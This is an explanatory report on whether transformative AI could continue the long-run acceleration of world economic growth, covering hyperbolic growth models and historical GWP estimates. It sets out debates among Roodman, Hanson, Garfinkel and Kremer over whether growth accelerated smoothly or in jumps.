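# Would transformative AI continue the long-run acceleration of economic growth?

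## What does it mean for growth to accelerate?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount of goods and services that an economy produces. For most of history, the world economy grew too slowly for people to notice in their lifetimes. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a post from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The growth rate seems to have climbed over thousands of years, then stayed fairly level for about a century. If artificial intelligence could do the work that people do, including the research behind new technology, growth might start speeding up again. It might also jump once to a faster pace and stay there, or carry on much as before. People on all sides of this argument use "faster" to mean different things, and simple arithmetic can show the differences.

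### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Davidson gives an equivalent formula, the number of people multiplied by their average income. For the distant past, this is almost the only way to estimate GWP. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimates that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, which makes a GWP of $1.6 billion. His figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion.

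GWP grows when population or average income grows, and for small changes the two growth rates add up. If population rises by 1% and average income by 2%, GWP rises by about 3%. This matters when comparing numbers from different authors. The Stanford economist Charles Jones often works with income per person. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he reports that it has grown at around 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. This does not conflict with the 3% for GWP, because the two figures measure different quantities.

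A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. The doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) for a growth rate g, gives the same information and is easier to picture. At 0.1% a year, an economy takes about 693 years to double and grows by 7% over a seventy-year lifetime. At 3% it doubles in 23 years, and at 30% in 2.6 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage, known as the "rule of 70", gives a good approximation at low rates and a slightly less accurate one at high rates (2.3 years at 30%).

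Growth at a fixed percentage is exponential. The yearly additions get bigger, so the everyday use of "exponential" to mean "faster and faster" is right in one sense. For example, an economy of size 100 growing at 3% a year adds 3 in the first year, and 6 a year once it has doubled. But the percentage and the doubling time stay the same. When economists in this debate talk about growth accelerating, they mean super-exponential growth, in which the percentage itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

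### One equation for slow, steady and accelerating growth

A single equation covers most of the cases:

dY/dt = kY^r

Here Y is output, dY/dt is how fast output is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the economy's size affects how fast it grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same equation for the capability of AI systems, and the mathematics is the same whatever is growing.

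Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of kY^(r−1). As the economy gets bigger, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays at k if r is exactly 1, and rises if r is above 1. In every case, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last one.

| r | Kind of growth | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000 | never |
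| 0.5 | quadratic | 1,000, then 1,414, then 2,000 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1,000, then 1,000, then 1,000 | never |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 1,000, then 707, then 500 | about 3,414 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 1,000, then 500, then 250 | 2,000 years |

In the r = 2 row, the growth rate is kY, so each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500 and the third 250, and the sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … never exceeds 2,000 years. After ten doublings, about 1,998 years have passed and the economy is 1,024 times its original size. The remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, all happen in the last two years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, and any r above 1 produces it.

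In the r = 2 case, the growth rate at any moment equals 1 divided by the number of years left. With 1,000 years to go it is 0.1%, with 33 years to go it is 3%, and with a little over three years to go it is 30%. Growth would stay near zero for many centuries, then climb from 3% to 30% within thirty years. Ord describes a faster version from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

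Real data need not give such a simple exponent. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his post, fits a version of this equation with random shocks to GWP estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and gets an r of about 1.55, though the early estimates are very rough. The equation is also only one way to model the feedback. Ord shows that with slightly different equations, the growth rate can keep rising forever without growth reaching infinity at any date, so hyperbolic growth is only one kind of super-exponential growth.

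### What to make of an infinity

No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. The economist Robert Solow, whose growth model is the textbook standard, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas" (quoted in Roodman's post). The equation must therefore stop describing the world by the date at which the curve goes vertical.

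In a well-known 1960 article, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with roughly eight billion people on Earth. It had stopped fitting the data long before then. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the article came out, and then fell by half.

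One objection to hyperbolic models, which Davidson (2021) takes up in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, is that they predict infinite output in finite time. This isn't decisive, because exponential growth also leads to absurdities, just more slowly. Jones points out that some bacteria can double every twenty minutes, and that an unchecked colony would match the mass of the Earth in two days. Exponential growth is still a good description of bacteria in a fresh dish until the food runs low and the curve bends into an S. Ord argues that hyperbolic growth could likewise fit the early part of a process very well, then give way to some limit whose effect was too small to matter at the start.

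The infinity also comes partly from calculus. The equation treats innovation as a series of infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to build and adopt, and Roodman observes that calculating growth in steps of finite length produces enormous numbers but never an infinite one.

The equation does not show how far up the curve it stays accurate, which is the most important thing to know in practice. Von Foerster's curve broke down at a growth rate of about 2%. A curve for output might bend at 5% or at 300%, and we could not predict which from k or r. We would have to know what would stop the acceleration. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economic models, names land and energy as inputs that have not recently held growth back much but could do so once production gets large enough.

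### Why ideas differ from other inputs

None of this explains why r would ever be above 1. The usual explanation starts with the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves all of it for everyone else. Jones, who calls ideas "infinitely usable", gives the example of a firm that wants to make a million workers more productive. Giving each of them a computer takes a million computers, but giving them all a spreadsheet program only requires someone to write the code once. A patent can legally stop people from using an idea, but the idea would not run short if the patent lapsed.

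Jones derives the economic consequence from the example of a factory. One can double its output by building an identical factory next door, with the same machines, the same kind of land and the same number of workers. Both factories can use the same blueprint, so doubling the physical inputs doubles output without any new ideas. If the stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns.

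Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. Four times as much can now be invested, so over the next generation each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36. Another generation takes it to 1,764. If technology stays at 1, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

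The inputs in this example follow the r = 2 rule exactly, but in steps. Each generation, every input grows by the square of its own size (1, then 4, then 36). This result depends on assuming that technology responds to investment as readily as machines do, and that a richer world produces more workers. Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with evidence from roughly the last hundred years.

### Transformative AI and the three possible outcomes

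Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all of the work people do, including research, and so can change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson cites a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, that uses the term for AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year. That is convenient for forecasting dates, but it makes fast growth true by definition. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define it as AI that lets machines substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth on their own. This report defines the technology by what it can do so that its effect on growth remains an open question.

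"Explosive growth" is also ambiguous. Davidson means GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He notes that electrification in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use the term for any super-exponential growth, whatever its level. Steady growth of 35% a year passes the 30% threshold without accelerating. If growth instead rises from 3% to 3.5% to 4% and keeps rising, it is accelerating but won't reach 30% for a long time. Below, "explosive growth" means GWP growth above 30% a year.

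The Trammell and Korinek survey describes models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it permanently, makes it rise without limit, or sends output to infinity at a finite date. A lower growth rate would not continue the long-run acceleration. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the last two cases both mean that the growth rate keeps rising until something stops it. That leaves three outcomes to distinguish: a lower growth rate, a permanently higher one, and one that keeps rising.

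AI might be very useful without making a lasting change to the growth rate. Suppose that after ten years it had made the world economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth would rise from 3% to about 4% for that decade and then return to 3%, and the world would stay 10% richer. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during a long period in which American income per person grew at a steady 2% a year. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), writes that AI is in some sense just the latest technology of this type, though he also thinks there is a case that this time is different.

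Growth could also accelerate in a single step, from one steady rate to a higher one. Trammell and Korinek cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it raised global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. An economy growing at a steady 3% a year is 4.4 times bigger after fifty years, while one growing at a steady 30% is about 500,000 times bigger. So after a large enough step, growth would run into physical limits within a lifetime, even without further acceleration.

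In the remaining case the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek show that a small difference in assumptions can separate this case from a one-time step up in the growth rate. In their simplest model, machines do everything labour can do, including building more machines. If each machine always builds the same number of new ones per year, the total grows at a fixed, though possibly high, percentage. If better technology lets each machine build more every year, growth is super-exponential. For example, the total might double in the first year and triple in the second.

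The three outcomes could look the same in the early years. If growth were moving gradually from 3% to a new steady rate of 10%, it would rise year after year until it got there, just as it would if it were going to keep rising indefinitely. A temporary boost would also begin with a rise. Growth of 3%, then 4%, then 5% would be a major change, but it would be consistent with all three outcomes.

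## Did growth rates really rise over the long run of history?

The case for expecting faster growth starts from the claim that growth has been speeding up for thousands of years. Nobody measured the world economy for most of that time, so historians have had to estimate its size. Roodman assembled a very long series of these estimates for his model of gross world product (GWP), and the growth rates below come from his totals at the start and end of each period.

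| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year | Doubling time of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1,160 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.05% | 0.04% | 1,630 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46% | 0.52% | 133 years |
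| 1820–1870 | 0.41% | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.79% | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 19 years |

Growth is far faster today than it was in the ancient world, and no plausible error in the early figures could change that conclusion. GWP rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. At 3% a year, that increase would take only about 360 years. If the estimate for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high or too low, the time required would change by less than eighty years. So growth at anything like the modern rate must have begun recently.

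How the world got from slow growth to fast growth is much less clear. On these figures, growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it, and it peaked between 1950 and 1973. The growth rate may have risen gradually, with setbacks, or it may have stayed low for thousands of years and then jumped once or a few times. We would have to trust the rows near the top of the table to choose between these histories.

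### How historians made the early figures

Roodman relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population up to 1400. A few ancient states, including China and Rome, held censuses. For other places, scholars estimated population from how many people a given kind of farming could support on a given area of land. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their treatment of the earlier periods was hypothetical, but said they had rarely "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

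The economist Michael Kremer used the same atlas for a classic 1993 paper on population and technology. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's numbers. As far as he could tell, all the figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

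Income is even harder to estimate. Roodman uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1 CE, 1000 CE and the years from 1500 onwards, and assumes a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BCE. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His estimate of income per person therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. The economist Brad De Long had earlier filled the gaps with a different rule, which has income rising between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison's later estimates have it falling.

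Estimated income per person hardly changes before 1000 CE, so the GWP figures for that period are little more than population multiplied by a constant. The table's two growth columns are therefore not independent evidence for that period.

Roodman takes his error ranges for population from a database of historical land use. They are ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. An error in the 1 CE figure alone could remove the apparent acceleration in early population growth. On the published figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If 252 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, an error of 50%, the two rates would be 0.041% and 0.037%.

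### Smooth acceleration with random shocks

Roodman's model treats the whole of history as one accelerating process with luck mixed in. Put loosely, the growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the growth rate from the previous section's equation, with s in place of k and B in place of r − 1, so growth tends to accelerate if B is above zero. The second, δ, is a constant drift up or down. Shocks such as a plague or a lucky invention have lasting effects because they change the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards and so the timing of everything that follows. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to price options on shares.

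When fitting the model, he gave the oldest GWP estimates about a third of the weight of the newest. His r of about 1.55 corresponds to a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then used the model to generate alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, GWP goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. When the simulations start from the world economy of 2019, the median date for infinity is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side.

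This range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the equation has the right form. The date also depends on the data used. Adding estimates from before 10,000 BCE, or using yearly figures after 1950, gives median dates between 2041 and 2073. When Roodman fits the same model to population instead of GWP, he gets 2175.

Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data up to a given date and then predicting the next observation. When he used data up to 1700 to predict GWP in 1820, the true figure was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the fast growth of the previous decades. Since 1990, the true figures have all been low relative to the predictions. These misses come in runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the model were right.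 He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

At 2019's GWP, the fitted equation gives expected growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. So the forecast for 2047 starts from a growth rate nearly twice the real one.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could have produced his result. He scaled all the figures down, changing the oldest most, and then scaled them up in the same way. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043, so the result holds if the early figures are all wrong in the same direction. The test is less informative about the errors that matter most here, such as a figure for 1 CE that is too low while the figures for 1000 and 1500 are accurate.

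Roodman's tests suggest that ancient data were not enough to predict the later course of growth. When he used only the earliest observations, the fitting procedure often failed to settle on any answer, and it became stable only once the data reached about 1500. Popular accounts of the trend have gone well beyond this evidence. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post about long-run growth, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted that growth would become infinite around the early 21st century.

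### A few jumps between steady rates

Economic history could instead consist of long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the last two million years into "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny, fast-growing part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. The new sector would be hard to notice in the totals for most of the first century, but after about 150 years it would be as large as the rest of the economy.

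Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to De Long's estimates of world output. The simpler one sums four exponential curves. The other has three, but allows each transition to be sharp or gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves with flexible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
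| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Projected next mode | about 2.6 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson prefers the flexible version. In it, farming replaced foraging quickly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so that transition was slow and would not reach its halfway point until 2020. The slow transition is how the model can give industry a doubling time of 6.3 years when the world economy has never doubled that fast. If the model is right, growth should have been speeding up over the past few decades, but GWP took 19 years to double after 2000.

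The projection of the next growth mode assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. In the flexible version, growth became about 250 times faster from foraging to farming, and about 140 times faster from farming to industry. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the other version, the shift to industry happens in two smaller steps, and a jump like one of those would give a doubling time of one or four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks therefore depends on whether we count the Industrial Revolution as one large jump or two smaller ones. The abstract of Hanson's later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

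To test both versions, Hanson fitted them to data from before 1900 and predicted growth over the next hundred years. World output rose 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the four-curve version and 22-fold from his preferred version.

His fit to the whole series also looks good, with an average error of 1.8% for the four-curve version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. However, each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a plain hyperbola, and the hyperbola didn't include random shocks, which could have improved its fit.

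The evidence on foraging is especially thin. It includes an estimate that half a million humans were alive at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman redid the calculation, multiplying the inhabited area by the population density, and got 9.65 million. He wrote to the estimate's author, who readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. With the corrected figure, population would have fallen by 10,000 BCE, when Roodman's series has 4 million people. The average growth rate over the full two million years would barely change, but there would be little reason to think growth was steady.

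### A single transition to modern growth

Garfinkel tested whether growth followed a hyperbolic trend from the start of farming until the 20th century. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (the r = 2 case). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes roughly this relationship in De Long's data. Garfinkel found very little support for the hypothesis before the Industrial Revolution.

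His main point is that modern data can't settle a question about premodern growth. If an economy didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew steadily at 2% a year, fitting Roodman's kind of equation to the whole period would give a B above zero, because growth is faster at the end, when the economy is larger. The fitted equation would show growth accelerating smoothly, even though the growth rate had only jumped once.

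Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population data that stopped at 1700. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, so the data are compatible with no acceleration. They are also compatible with fairly strong acceleration, since the top of the interval is close to Roodman's 0.55.

Giving longer periods more weight made the exponent significantly positive for most of the dates he tried. But that result came mainly from one data point, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, there was again no significant acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

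Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological evidence. Researchers use radiocarbon dating to count how many human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits survive from each period in a region, then treat the count as a rough guide to population. Many of the resulting graphs show a burst of growth around the time intensive farming began, followed by a flat or declining population. This looks more like separate surges than a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel worked from published graphs without analysing the data, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that this evidence is useless for the question.

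The table at the start of this section shows growth rising from 1500 onwards, well before steam power mattered. Garfinkel thinks part of this rise was a fluke. After Europeans reached the Americas, crops such as maize and potatoes spread to Europe and Asia, where farmers could grow them on land too poor for wheat or rice. Population rose as a result, but this could only happen once.

Garfinkel's positive case for a single transition comes from economic history. Before industry, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this put a soft limit on output. The breakthroughs of the Industrial Revolution came disproportionately from Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. That is hard to explain if a larger population was the main cause of faster growth. He also points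 out that for much of its history, South Korea's economy has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's. Factors other than population size can clearly hold growth back, and growth can surge when they disappear.

Garfinkel concludes that the data are too poor to favour smooth acceleration over a single transition. He leans towards a single transition because it fits better with what economic historians have written.

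### Replies to the critique

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the estimates for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too noisy to use, but he didn't think this helped the case against smooth acceleration much. Discarding them removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since estimated growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve would predict. That leaves our prior beliefs and the fact that growth is much faster now than it was in the distant past.

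Christiano thought smooth acceleration was the better starting assumption, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and matches the period since 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce a steady rise in that period. I find it hard to see how the data since 1500 could distinguish between these two explanations.

They also disagreed about the causes. Garfinkel had listed many differences between industrial and farming economies, including energy, education, finance, political institutions and organised research. Christiano objected that if all of these affect growth and each changed at its own pace, growth should have accelerated gradually, whereas a sudden jump would require them to have changed together. Garfinkel answered that they seem to have changed within the same few centuries and that historians often describe one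 change setting off another, though he admitted that these explanations are never fully satisfying. Christiano also argued that a delay of a few centuries in China is small on this timescale, and that China might have had an industrial revolution after Europe's anyway.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on the strong form of the hypothesis, since any B above zero is enough for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also complained that people compare these models by eye, without saying how large or persistent the random errors should be, so almost any curve can seem to fit. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that they are all in the past.

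The economic historian Anton Howes also advised caution with totals of any kind, because even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in GWP when most of the economy was farming. The data can therefore be flat over a period when a lot was invented.

### What each history implies about the future

If growth has accelerated smoothly for 12,000 years, we should expect a further rise, and the slower growth since 1973 needs explaining. If history consists of a few jumps, growth should stay near its present rate until the next jump. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that growth would be slower than on a smooth curve until then, but might afterward become substantially faster. If there was only one transition, the past offers no pattern to continue, and a further rise would need its own cause.

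Jumps and smooth acceleration differ less than they seem to, because past jumps also suggest that growth could speed up again. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50%. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* argues that if modern growth began as a new mode, a still faster one might be possible. Neither argument establishes when the next jump would happen, and a jump 5,000 years from now would have nothing to do with this century's AI systems.

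The probability of another jump in the next hundred years depends on whether we count jumps per year or per doubling of the economy. Christiano favours counting per doubling, on the grounds that a world that does more in a century has more chances to change. The table shows the chance of another jump within a century if jumps arrive at random at their average rate since 10,000 BCE and the economy grows by 3% a year.

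| Jumps since 10,000 BCE | Counting by years | Counting by doublings of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Two (farming and industry) | 1.7% | 42% |
| One (industry only) | 0.8% | 24% |

Whether we count in years or doublings affects these percentages far more than whether we count one jump or two. None of them deserves much confidence, because they are based on so few jumps. But they do show that someone could accept Garfinkel's history entirely and still think another jump this century was quite likely, or accept Hanson's and think it very unlikely.

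### Is ignorance a reason to expect anything?

Davidson's "ignorance perspective" doesn't require choosing between these histories. We may not trust any detailed explanation of why growth rose, or of why it has been roughly constant since 1900, but we do know that it rose a great deal. Without a better understanding of the causes, we shouldn't rule out another rise. Christiano reaches a similar view, and sums up the historical evidence on a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

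The argument's premise is sound, because modern growth looks recent and unusual even if the ancient data contain large errors. The argument works well against anyone who assumes that growth of 3% a year is fixed. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on the previous thousand years would have failed to predict the rise in growth that followed.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to expect a rise. If we don't know why growth sped up, we also don't know what keeps it going, so we can't rule out a long slowdown either. The argument doesn't give a probability, and the table above shows how far apart two reasonable guesses can be. We also have some evidence to go on. Christiano himself says that several decades of slowing growth should raise our estimate of the chance of stagnation.

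World population growth, which peaked in 1968, is a useful comparison. An observer at the time who ignored the causes of growth would have had the same grounds for considering a further rise possible. Instead, growth slowed as women in most of the world began to have fewer children. It wasn't foolish to consider a further rise, but evidence about family size would have been far more useful than another thousand years of population estimates.

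## Why would accumulating knowledge make growth faster?

A feedback loop between ideas and population is one explanation for the long-run acceleration of growth. New ideas raise output, higher output feeds more people, and more people come up with more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a short model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. If he is right, this loop drove the acceleration, and we can ask whether anything would make growth accelerate again.

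### Kremer's model

The model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A × P^a × T^(1−a)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − a is land's share in production. The amount of land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. A larger population produces more in total but less per person, because each person has less land to work with. If a is 2/3, eight times as many people produce only four times as much, so output per person halves.

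Kremer next assumes that population adjusts until income per person is at subsistence, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. When income is above that level, population grows, land per person shrinks and income falls back. When income is below it, population declines until income returns to subsistence. Income per person is A × P^(a−1), so for it to stay constant, P must rise in proportion to A^(1/(1−a)). If a is 2/3, that is the cube of A, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

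The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use the same idea at once, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = cP

Here c measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so:

growth rate of P = cP / (1−a)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is the r = 2 equation from the first section, so growth is hyperbolic.

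Suppose that 100 million people take 1,000 years to improve technology by 10%. Population can then rise by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.331, to 133 million. The better technology multiplies output by 1.1 and the extra people multiply it by 1.21, for a total of 1.331. Output has then grown as much as population, so income per person is back at its starting level. But 133 million people need only 751 years to make the next 10% improvement. That raises the population to 177 million, who need 564 years to make the one after that. Each step takes about three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many steps would fit into about 4,000 years.

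Growth accelerates only if a larger population improves technology faster and better technology feeds a larger population. If technology improved at a fixed rate whatever the population, population would grow exponentially. If population didn't respond to the food supply, a fixed number of people would improve technology at a fixed rate, and growth would again be exponential.

### Did better technology really produce more people?

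According to Malthusian theory, better technology before industrialization raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population (Ashraf and Galor 2011, *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*). The surviving wage records roughly fit this. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) cites studies that found that English real wages were nearly the same in 1800 as in 1300, and that wages in Athens in 328 BCE were about the same as those in 15th-century Britain. World population grew several-fold between 328 BCE and 1800.

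However, the adjustment was looser than Kremer's simple model requires. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 while allowing for the effect of plagues on wages. They found that population growth pushed wages down only weakly, so wages could stay away from subsistence for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution.

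Kremer also has a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to adjust to new technology. As technological progress speeds up, population falls behind and income slowly rises. He assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so population growth eventually slows. The simple model is therefore meant to describe only the period before that slowdown.

### Population growth since one million BCE

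If the simple model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population size should be a straight line through zero. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Population grew 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people, and the line passed almost exactly through zero. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

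The table uses Kremer's slope to calculate how long each doubling of world population should have taken, and compares this with the estimates he used.

| Rise in world population | Time from the fitted line | Time in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 954 years | about 1,100 years |
| 200 to 400 million | 477 years | about 870 years |
| 400 to 800 million | 239 years | about 305 years |
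| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 119 years | about 125 years |
| 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 60 years | about 65 years |

The fit is worst in the second row, which covers the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Kremer chose the slope to fit these same data, so the match in the other rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Garfinkel's objections that the early figures are unreliable and that growth may have risen in a single jump also apply here.

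Kremer anticipated some of this, and pointed out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and from the period after 200 BCE alone. When he gave longer periods more weight, the relationship remained but explained only 62% of the variation.

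Another problem is that the highest growth rates in his data come from 1950 to 1990, when one of the simple model's main assumptions no longer held. The model assumes that incomes stay at subsistence, but in much of the world they were far above it and rising.

The test does count against one rival theory, in which existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more, regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that this theory can match the history of population only if the growth rate of technology rises eightfold each time technology doubles. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. The relationship could have changed just before then, but Kremer reasonably finds it more plausible that research depends on having people to do it.

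Roodman adds that Kremer tested a theory as well as a curve, whereas a sum of exponentials like Hanson's has less theory behind it. Kremer's theory also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the shape of world population growth.

### Regions separated by rising seas

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. People in these regions had almost no contact with those in the others until about 1500 CE. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were at the time of Columbus.

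| Region | Land area | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million km² | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million km² | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million km² | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 km² | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 km² | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of Australia lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked some mainland Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer notes that if technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

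This is better evidence than the world totals, because no plausible error in the estimates would change the order of the largest regions. But there are only five regions, and land area could matter in other ways. For example, a larger landmass has more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate, which would also produce denser populations and more advanced technology, even if the number of inventors made no difference.

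The model is less accurate on the actual population densities. Kremer chose a value of c that made it reproduce the density of Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500. It then gives 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. That value of c is also more than six times the one implied by his world data. It implies that the population of Europe, Asia and Africa was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity about 73 years later. Kremer gets closer if he starts with a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. So the comparison supports the claim that larger populations advance faster, but we can't use it to estimate how much faster.

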